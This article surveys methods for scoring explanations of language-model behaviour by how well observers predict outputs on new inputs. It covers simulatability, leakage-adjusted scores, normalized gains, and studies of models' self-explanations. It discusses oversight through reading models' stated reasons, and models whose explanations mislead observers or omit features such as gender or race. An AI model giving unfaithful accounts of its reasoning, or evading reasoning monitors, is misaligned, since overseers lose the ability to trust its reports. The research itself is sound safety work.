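# Scoring stated rules by how well they predict a model's behavior on new inputs

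## What it means to score a stated rule

A *stated rule* is a claim in words about what a language model does across a range of inputs, such as "it refuses whenever a request mentions a minor" or "it rates older patients as more likely to have heart disease." The model the rule describes is the *target model*. A researcher may write the rule after reading the target model's answers, or a second model may write it. The target model may also write a rule about its own behavior, which is called a *self-explanation*. Scoring a stated rule means measuring how closely it matches the target model's behavior on *probe inputs*, which are new inputs that weren't used to produce the rule.

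Much of the research deals with explanations of a single answer, which count as stated rules if they imply something about other inputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a clear example. When prompted to explain an animation script, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that one small function returns in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation is that the parameter names, "max" and "min", misled it, which implies that the mistake should go away under other names. Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters "a" and "b", and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A probe input made or chosen as a variant of an input already explained is called a *counterfactual*.

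### A classifier and three statements of its rule

Real behaviors are messy, so it helps to begin with a simple one. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) worked with target models that read a string of five words and output "True" or "False" according to a very simple rule. One such classifier might output "True" when the input contains the word "lizard". An investigator who does not know this rule has seen four of the classifier's answers. It gave "True" to *lizard chair green walk seven* and *lizard paper north open milk*, and "False" to *table green seven walk open* and *music north paper chair slow*.

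At least three statements agree with all four answers. Statement A is that the input contains the word "lizard". Statement B is that it starts with that word. Statement C, which is looser, is that it mentions an animal. The investigator has no evidence for preferring one until the model answers five probe inputs.

| Probe input | Target model | A: contains "lizard" | B: starts with "lizard" | C: contains an animal |
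|---|---|---|---|---|
| stone river lizard cloud lamp | True | True | False (wrong) | True |
| dog stone river cloud lamp | False | False | False | True (wrong) |
| lizard frog river cloud lamp | True | True | True | True |
| gecko stone river cloud lamp | False | False | False | True (wrong) |
| stone river cloud lamp lizard | True | True | False (wrong) | True |
| Agreement | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

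B and C have the same total score, which doesn't show that their faults are opposite. B is too narrow and misses inputs that the classifier accepts, while C is too broad and lets in dogs and geckos. The score also depends on which probes the investigator tried. If all five had only moved "lizard" to a new position, C would have tied with A for the top score. The probe *lizard frog river cloud lamp* doesn't help compare the three statements, because they all predict it correctly.

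Sherburn and colleagues found that they could not determine exactly what a rule was without testing altered inputs. For example, you can't tell whether a rule about the word "dog" is case-sensitive until you try "DOG". Their alterations include changes of case, synonyms, common misspellings and changes of position, any of which could be used to test the lizard classifier.

### Three ways to get the number

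The table does not show who or what made the predictions in its last three columns. One method is to give a reader the statement and each probe input, and ask what the target model will output. This reader, called the *observer*, may be a person but in recent work is more often another language model. An explanation's *simulatability* is how well an observer can predict the target model's outputs from it. The observer has to guess where the statement is incomplete. Statement A, for example, does not determine what happens when "Lizard" begins a sentence. An observer with no statement would also get some probes right, by common sense or luck. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had their observers predict both with and without the explanation, and credited the explanation only with the improvement.

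The investigator can also apply the statement directly. For example, a one-line program can check whether a string contains "lizard", so the score doesn't depend on a reader's guesses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this kind of score *fidelity*. When an explanation is itself a procedure that makes decisions, its fidelity is how accurately those decisions match the original model's. Statement C is harder to apply this way, because the program would need somebody's list of animals. A rule such as "it refuses requests that seem manipulative" can't be applied without an observer to judge which requests seem manipulative, so the score depends on that observer's judgment.

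A third method compares the stated rule directly with the correct one, without probe inputs. An *equivalence judge*, which can be a person or a model, decides whether the two sentences mean the same thing. This requires knowing the correct rule in advance, as researchers do when they have trained the target model to follow it, which makes the behavior an *implanted behavior*. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge for much of their work. In the examples in its instructions, "does not start with the word 'coast'" matches a longer sentence meaning that "coast" is not the first word, but does not match a rule about words that begin with the letter c.

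On the lizard classifier, the judge would pass A and fail both B and C. B therefore scores three fifths on probe agreement but zero on the judge's equivalence verdict. Both results are valid. Probe agreement gives partial credit to a rule that is roughly right, while an equivalence verdict treats it the same as any other wrong rule. The methods can also disagree in the other direction, when a rule worded quite differently from the intended one fits the behavior just as well. Sherburn and colleagues decided to count such a rule as correct.

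### Why the original cases do not count

All three statements scored four out of four on the answers the investigator used to write them. These perfect scores are almost uninformative, because the investigator would have discarded any statement that scored lower. A list of the four inputs and their labels would also score four out of four, but it would not predict the label of a fifth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the general requirement as independence, meaning that a check on an explanation has to be able to refute it. The paper traces this requirement to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 required an explanation to have empirical content and be testable.

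Another problem with explanations of single answers is that they tend to contain the answer. If the explanation reads "this is True because the word 'lizard' appears", an observer asked to predict the label of that same input can copy it from the explanation. This is *leakage*, in which the explanation gives away the output without describing how the target model decides. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, criticized earlier studies for this because observers had predicted the output for the same input that the explanation was about. Partly for this reason, they tested observers on counterfactuals instead.

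### Plausible, predictive, causal

People who call an explanation good may mean that it convinces a reader, that it allows correct predictions, or that it names what actually produced the output. In practice, an explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Plausibility is the easiest to measure, since it only requires asking people, but it is the least informative about the target model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not need it. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation of the model's reasons. If the explanation is false, it does more harm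 by being convincing.

Chen and colleagues give an example of a sensible explanation that predicts badly. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. The model answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Across their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how often predictions based on it were correct. Those models are old now, but the distinction between a plausible explanation and a predictive one does not depend on them. Conversely, "all birds can fly" is false, but it would be an excellent explanation of a model that answers "yes" when someone asks whether penguins fly.

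A rule can predict a model's behavior without identifying its cause. Suppose a classifier responds to the word "lizard", and every input collected so far that contains "lizard" also contains "green", and vice versa. The rule "contains the word 'green'" would predict the classifier perfectly on those inputs but name the wrong word. An input with only one of the two words would expose the error, so deliberately changing inputs is more informative than collecting more similar ones. But even a rule that passes every such test may not explain what happens inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. A researcher may find that a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, predict whether it will refuse. This is a correlation, and an earlier step may cause both the activations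 and the refusal. To show that the activations matter, the researcher has to change them and see whether refusals change too.

"Cause" therefore has two senses here. It can mean a feature of the input that changes the output when altered, like the parameter names in the Gemma case, or it can mean the computation that connects that feature to the output. Karvonen and colleagues make claims only about the first. They define an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments on the prompt can test, and they set aside the model's internal workings and the training data behind the behavior.

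Researchers use the term *faithfulness* in both a causal and a predictive sense. In the basic, causal sense, an explanation is faithful if it matches how the target model reaches its outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring this property, still treats its validation as an open problem. The true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with. Many researchers therefore test predictions instead. Sherburn and colleagues even define a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes behavior on a wide enough range of held-out inputs, though they add that a high score on their own benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. Mayne and colleagues connect the two senses with the principle that a faithful explanation should help an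 observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, if a model changes its diagnosis of heart disease when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age.

### Why people want the score

People who rely on an AI system need to predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) starts from this need and describes explanations as the conventional way to meet it. The need is greater in AI safety, because some oversight methods consist of reading a model's stated reasons and looking for signs of trouble. If those reasons are systematically unfaithful, such methods provide only what Mayne and colleagues call an "illusion of transparency". In a summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and explains that it does not consider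 gender or race. A reader will expect the same decision for the same applicant with the gender switched, but can only check this by switching the gender and seeing what the model decides.

Developers have lacked a good way of doing this at scale. In its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this as the gap they hope to fill. Earlier tests relied on subtle misbehavior. A typical one planted a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and checked whether a model that followed the cue admitted it. Newer models mostly stopped following such cues, which left the tests with little to measure. Anthropic nonetheless expected Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning to be reasonably faithful, and reported that monitoring such reasoning had been routinely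 useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as among the most capable the company had tested at controlling its own reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

Researchers who want such a score disagree about what it should reward. Mayne and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues before them, score an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict the model's behavior. The evidence for this view is mostly measurements of how much models' own explanations help. Others would check the rule itself, without an observer, by running it or comparing it with a known rule. Joshi and colleagues want causal evidence before anyone claims a mechanism, however good the predictions are.

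Their differences are sharpest on practical questions. Several rules may fit every input tested so far, and choosing different probe inputs may reverse a ranking. The score may also reflect the observer more than the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that some observers predicted well from little more than the names of the possible labels. Equivalence judges also make errors. It is uncertain how far a safety evaluation can rely on any of these scores, because Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had previously exposed implanted behaviors and found that none helped predict behaviors that had arisen naturally.

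## Scoring an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict

The best argument for judging explanations by prediction is that readers usually need an explanation so they can predict what the model will do with the next case. An explanation that doesn't improve their predictions is no use to them, however accurate it is. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The printout is a perfectly faithful account of how the model works, but nobody could read it and predict a single answer.

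Investigators can also check predictions, whereas the target model's real reasons are usually hidden from them. The same test works for a paragraph of reasoning, a list of important words or a set of similar cases, so investigators can compare very different explanations on one scale. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) argue in *ALMANACS* that a fully faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate predictions on new inputs, so an explanation that doesn't allow them must be unfaithful or incomplete. Mayne and colleagues point to a precedent in LIME and SHAP, two older methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a much simpler one to its behavior around a single input. Both choose the simple model that predicts best. A self-explanation can serve as a simple model of this kind, written in words.

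Turning the idea into a sound measurement took most of a decade, largely because observers could often predict well without learning anything from the explanation.

### Predicting before and after an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed several experiments with people instead. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different one. According to Poché and colleagues, the explainable-AI program of DARPA, the US defense research agency, soon adopted a similar definition of simulatability.

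Forward simulation in this form is often too easy, because many explanations include the output. LIME, for example, lists the features that pushed the model toward its answer and shows the predicted probability next to them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and asked them to predict the outputs of small neural networks. Some networks labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

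In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal credited the explanations with any improvement, though a second look at the examples may have helped a little too. They also ran a counterfactual test, in which the students saw an edited input and predicted the model's output, rather than inventing an edit that would change it. Later work has mostly followed this version.

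Hase and Bansal took two other precautions that matter for later work. They chose inputs on which the model was wrong as often as it was right, because someone can usually predict the output of a mostly accurate model by guessing the correct label. They also made the students answer every item. Otherwise, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs could have earned a high score on those alone.

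Of the five kinds of explanation tested, two had a clear effect. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, compared with an average of 71 percent before explanations. Prototype, which shows the most similar case the model has learned from, raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, compared with an average of 63 percent. The margins of error were almost as large as the gains. The other results were compatible with no effect, including those for a composite of the other four methods.

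One failure shows why a true explanation may not help. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a method called Anchor explained this with a rule about the word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words. The rule only covers reviews that contain "bittersweet", so the students who read it learned nothing about how the model would rate the edited review.

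The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The composite was among the highest rated, although it produced no clear gain. On the movie reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove there is no relationship, but it does mean that asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

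### Separating the explanation from the answer it gives away

LIME and the other methods in that study produce feature weights, rules and examples. The leakage problem returned with explanations written in ordinary sentences, because observers were again predicting the output for the explained input. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and one of the choices was "exhaustion", so an observer could pick it without reading the question.

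Throwing out explanations that leak the answer would leave very little to score. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time on one dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97 percent of the time on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know whether an explanation contained anything useful besides the answer, and did not consider a leak a fault in itself.

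Their observer was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained to predict the target model's outputs. For each case they checked whether it was right in three conditions: with the input alone, with the explanation alone, and with both. A case counts as leaking if the observer gets it right from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is then

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

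where LAS₀ is the observer's accuracy with both input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone, over the non-leaking cases only. LAS₁ is the same difference over the leaking cases.

A made-up example shows why the cases are split. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and that the observer is right 80 percent of the time from the input alone. Accuracy rises to 100 percent with the leaking explanations and falls to 70 percent with the other 100, which are misleading. The plain gain over all the cases is 17 points, which looks excellent. LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is the average of +20 and −10, or 5 points.

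On SNLI, the observer was 93.7 percent accurate when given one model's explanations, but those explanations had a LAS of −15.8 points, mainly because those that didn't give away the answer misled the observer. Human-written explanations had a LAS of 4.3 points on SNLI and 14.7 on the commonsense questions. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, which is what LAS was meant to control for.

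LAS doesn't entirely remove the problem of leakage. If 97 percent of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3 percent. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that heavy leakage may overwhelm the averaging. Leakage also still raises the leaking half of the score, because an observer that can copy the answer will fix most of the mistakes it made from the input alone. *RORA* (2024) lists LAS among the methods that leakage can still fool, and proposes detecting the words that leak the answer and training an observer to ignore them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) has a neater solution. It shows a "student" model the explanations during training but not during the test, so the student can't copy answers from them.

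### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues avoided leakage by testing observers on counterfactuals. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several facts (such as whether a pear would sink in water), and choose the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Language models wrote the counterfactuals, which were new questions or posts related to each explanation. The observers were human annotators for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the other task.

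Annotators could disagree about what an explanation allowed them to infer. In one example, the model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought an observer could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation included nothing about turtles or sharks.

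Chen and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by treating the prediction as logical entailment. The observer judges whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to the new question. Observers may fill gaps with common knowledge, but they have to follow the explanation where the two conflict. If the model has said that omnivores can use chopsticks, the observer should predict that it will say pigs can use them too. If it has said only that omnivores can eat meat, the observer can't predict its answer about chopsticks, so that question isn't scored.

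They then compute two numbers from the questions that remain:

precision = questions where the prediction matches the target model's answer ÷ questions where the observer could make a prediction

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Similarity can mean how many words two questions share. The statement "humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider variety of questions.

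On StrategyQA, precision averaged about 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-4's explanations scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's. Precision did not clearly differ between models reasoning before they answered and justifying their answers afterward, which surprised Chen and colleagues, who had expected reasoning that came first to be more revealing. Precision was higher on the task of choosing replies, at 89 percent, even though the models chose the preferred reply less often than they answered StrategyQA questions correctly. A model therefore does not necessarily explain itself better on tasks that it finds easier.

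A score like this is useful only if bad explanations score low. To check this, Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the answer it had rejected. These forced explanations had a precision of 38.2 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for the normal ones. A figure below 50 makes sense because an observer who believes an argument for the wrong answer will tend to predict the opposite of what the model does.

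Precision had almost no correlation with people's plausibility ratings (0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another). Noisy ratings can't account for this, because annotators' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues concluded that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make them any more predictive. Precision did not correlate with generality either.

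However, dropping the "cannot tell" cases can let a narrow explanation score well. On StrategyQA, this removed about 41 percent of the generated questions. Suppose an explanation comes with ten new questions, and the observer can make a prediction on only two of them but gets both right. Its precision is 100 percent, and its generality may also be high if the two questions are very different, because neither score counts the other eight. Hase and Bansal had required an answer to every item to avoid rewarding such narrow explanations.

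Precision also doesn't account for how well observers predict without an explanation, and some of the 80 percent would have been correct anyway. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured this baseline, again on StrategyQA. On one set of new questions, the stronger of its two model observers predicted 63 percent of the answers correctly before seeing an explanation. Explanations still improved predictions by both people and models on average. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also includes this baseline.

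### A benchmark where no explanation helped

Mills and colleagues had already included such a control in ALMANACS, a benchmark that runs without human observers. Its yes-or-no questions cover twelve topics relevant to safety, including harmful requests, hiring decisions, sycophancy, power seeking and self-preservation. The questions deliberately have no objectively correct answer. If they were about calculus, a calculus lesson would help an observer predict any model that usually gets calculus right, even though the lesson contains no information about the model.

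Each question comes from a template, which is a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. The training questions use only some of the phrases. The test questions combine those phrases in new ways and add phrases that never appeared in training. This is meant to stop an observer from succeeding just by interpolating between familiar cases. GPT-4 acted as the observer. For each test question, it read the ten most similar training questions with the target model's answers and, except in the control condition, an explanation of each answer. It never saw an explanation for the test question itself, since that could reveal the target model's answer.

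The observer had to predict the probability that the target model would say yes. Mills and colleagues scored it mainly by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability *q* is from the true probability *p*:

divergence = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

A perfect prediction scores 0. If the true probability is 0.8 and the observer says 0.6, the divergence is about 0.09.

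They tested four kinds of explanation on two small open models from 2023: the target model's own step-by-step reasoning, a similar question that had received a different answer, and two kinds of lists of the words that had most influenced the output. None of the four reliably improved on the control. Without explanations, the average divergence was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With them, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. There were isolated successes, such as on sycophancy, where the contrasting questions reduced the first model's divergence from 0.19 to 0.15.

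To test whether GPT-4 was just bad at using explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a formula that added up five weighted features of the question. The divergence was 0.54 without an explanation. A rough description of which features mattered reduced it to 0.30, and the actual weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least when the target was as simple as a weighted sum.

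The result was a serious setback for the four methods, but it doesn't prove that their explanations were false. The argument from necessity applies to explanations that are both faithful and complete. An explanation that names only one of five influences may be true and still not help an observer predict. The target models were also small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the finding is weak evidence about how well current models explain themselves.

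### Dividing by the room for improvement

Most recent work reports the simulatability gain, which is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still defines simulatability as this difference. But a gain of five points is modest if the observer started at 60 percent, and it is all that anyone could achieve if the observer started at 95. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, to get the *normalized simulatability gain*:

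NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled the observer. Unlike Chen and colleagues' precision, the score includes every probe input, because the observer must always choose an answer.

| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Simulatability gain | NSG |
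|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

In the first row, the explanation fixed a third of the observer's mistakes. In the third, it fixed a fifth of them, but that is only one percentage point, or one answer with 100 probe inputs. If the observer had gotten one more answer right, the NSG would have doubled to 0.40 and passed the first row's 0.33. Two fewer right answers would have made it negative. In the first row, one more right answer would raise the NSG only to 0.37.

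Mayne and colleagues warn that the score gets noisier as the denominator shrinks, which makes the choice of observer, probe inputs and dataset critical. Their own baselines were mostly around 70 percent, low enough to avoid the worst of the noise. Even at those baselines, normalizing can change a ranking. Explanations by Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the observers' accuracy by 7.5 points and those by Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.4, but Opus had the higher NSG, at 28 percent against 27, because observers could already predict Opus better without explanations. An NSG is therefore best read together with the observers' accuracy with and without explanations.

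### When the target model is partly random

The formula sets 100 percent accuracy as the goal, which assumes that the target model's answers are predictable in principle. But language models often generate words partly at random, so the same question may get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next.

Suppose the target model in effect flips a coin on a fifth of the probe inputs and is consistent on the rest. An observer who knows everything about the model will be right on all the consistent inputs but only half of the coin flips, for an accuracy of 90 percent. If the observer's accuracy without an explanation was 70 percent, the highest possible NSG is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. An explanation that raises accuracy to 80 percent scores only 0.33, even though that is half of the possible improvement. The highest possible score also depends on the accuracy without an explanation. If that were 85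 percent, no explanation could score above 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two of their target models by asking each the same questions many times and calculating the NSG of an ideal observer that always predicts the model's most common answer. The ceiling was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 91.0 percent for Google's Gemma-3-27B. The measured scores were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so randomness in the models' answers accounts for less than half of each shortfall from a perfect score. Dividing each score by its ceiling widens the gap between the models, giving 46 percent for Qwen and 38 percent for Gemma.

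Predicting probabilities, as in ALMANACS, avoids the ceiling. If the target model says yes 70 percent of the time, an observer who predicts 70 percent gets a divergence of zero. This method requires access to the model's output probabilities or many repeated runs, which take more compute than a single answer. It would also give credit for explaining that the model is undecided. Mayne and colleagues think that a perfectly faithful model would include such uncertainty in its explanations, but they never saw a model do this.

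All of these scores depend on outputs that an observer can clearly get right or wrong. Two good summaries of the same document may share hardly a sentence, so asking an observer to predict the exact text would be unfair. Chen and colleagues suggested mixing the real output with fakes and asking the observer to pick it out. Karvonen and colleagues instead have observers judge yes-or-no claims about what the target model will do when the prompt changes. The observers do this with and without the model's explanation of some odd behavior or mistake. In tests on two Qwen models with five observers of very different strength, the explanations the models gave before any special training did not help the observers.

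## How much models' own explanations help

Qwen3-8B was one of the two models whose explanations failed to help Karvonen and colleagues' observers. But when Mayne and colleagues asked it more ordinary questions, its explanations fixed 29 percent of the observers' mistakes. So models' own explanations clearly help in some settings, but it is harder to say how far this extends, or whether someone else's explanation would have helped just as much.

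### Eighteen models on seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3). They ranged from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to some of the leading commercial models of January 2026. Each question described a case in a few sentences and asked for one of two answers. Six of the seven datasets were standard tables about people, such as patients who may have diabetes, employees who may be about to quit and bank customers who may accept an offer. The seventh, Moral Machines, consisted of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar questions. Paired cases in the tables differed in at most two features.

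The target model answered the first question in each pair and explained its answer. Five observer models then predicted its answer to the second question, once knowing only its first answer and once with the explanation as well. Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. At the top of that NSG range, the explanations fixed about a third of the observers' mistakes.

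Larger models explained themselves better, but only up to a point. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with every increase in size, from 11 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 36 percent at 32 billion. Gemma 3 jumped from 18 percent at 1 billion parameters to 37 percent at 4 billion and then stopped improving. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34 percent, and the more capable Opus 4.5 scored 28 percent. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Later training may matter more. In Olmo 3, an open family with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the NSG stayed flat or fell while the models learned to predict text, then rose as the developers turned them into assistants.

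The NSG varied widely between datasets. Across all the models, it was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 percent on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the observers' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent there, compared with 33.7 percent overall. A good average therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will explain itself on a new kind of question.

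The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, and explanations of low-confidence answers raised it by 4.5, even though the confident answers were no more likely to be correct. A model's stated confidence may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to trust its explanation than whether to trust its answer. The pattern was consistent in the commercial models but not in the smaller open ones.

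### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in 15.1 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9 percent for the smallest Gemma. Among the commercial models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures probably overstate the harm the explanations did, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right before reading them, and some cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

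One of the dilemmas shows how a reasonable explanation can mislead. A car can go straight into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. This principle doesn't depend on gender, so an observer would expect the same choice with four women in the car and four men on the crossing. But in that version GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models chose the outcome in which the men died in both versions. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question, so chance could have produced either reversal, but it is less likely to have produced both.

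In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and did not mention race or marital status. When the executive was instead Black and divorced, the model predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000.

To see whether models in such cases were hiding their biases, Mayne and colleagues checked which changes to a question made misleading explanations more common. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation raised the rate of misleading explanations, but changing their race, sex or age had almost no effect. In the breast cancer data, the rate was 1.83 times as high when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the relevant features, and were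 not generally covering up social bias. But the models had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone on these questions, so the result is weak evidence about models that do have one.

### Why the gains vary so much

Hong and Roth found both larger and smaller gains in a single study. Their target models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Explanations raised a weaker observer model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Hong and Roth also recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or by about 15 correct predictions out of 700, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

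The gains vary partly because a stronger observer has less room to improve. Mayne and colleagues saw the same pattern, with their two strongest observers gaining about 5 points and the other three gaining 11 or 12. In Hong and Roth's study, the weaker observer was right only 40.5 percent of the time on one set of questions before it read the explanations, which is worse than flipping a coin. It could decline to make a prediction, so this figure probably counts unanswered questions as failures. If so, some of the 30-point gain came from the observer answering more often.

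Observers also start with different biases. Those in Mayne and colleagues' study expected the answer to change too often. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 percent with one. Hong and Roth worried about the opposite error, in which an observer repeats the target model's first answer. Explanations usually reduced that error too, especially when the first answer was factually wrong.

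How much explanations help also depends on the new questions. Hong and Roth's human participants gained 6 points on questions that added background facts to the original, but lost 2 on questions written by GPT-3.5. Their comments help explain the difference. They did well when an explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Some explanations were distracting. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that the model would consider police officers' work dangerous.

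Explanations may have done so well on Mayne and colleagues' tables because every patient in the diabetes data has the same eight features, so an explanation that picks out the important ones also applies to the next patient. The behaviors Karvonen and colleagues collected vary much more, and a cause such as a misleading parameter name may matter in only one of them. Training Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to write better explanations helped weak observers, but the new explanations misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

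The form of the explanation can make an even bigger difference. In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had three small target models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations were the target model's own, either step-by-step reasoning before the answer or a short justification after it. Others came from feature attribution, which finds the most influential parts of the passage by altering it and checking how the model's answer changes. A template turned each result into a statement that the model had relied mainly on a certain sentence or word.

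| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's short justification | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

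The numbers are percentage-point gains in how often GPT-5 mini predicted the exact answer. Quoting one sentence from the passage helped far more than the model's own justification did. Having another model rewrite the attribution in smoother prose removed most of the benefit.

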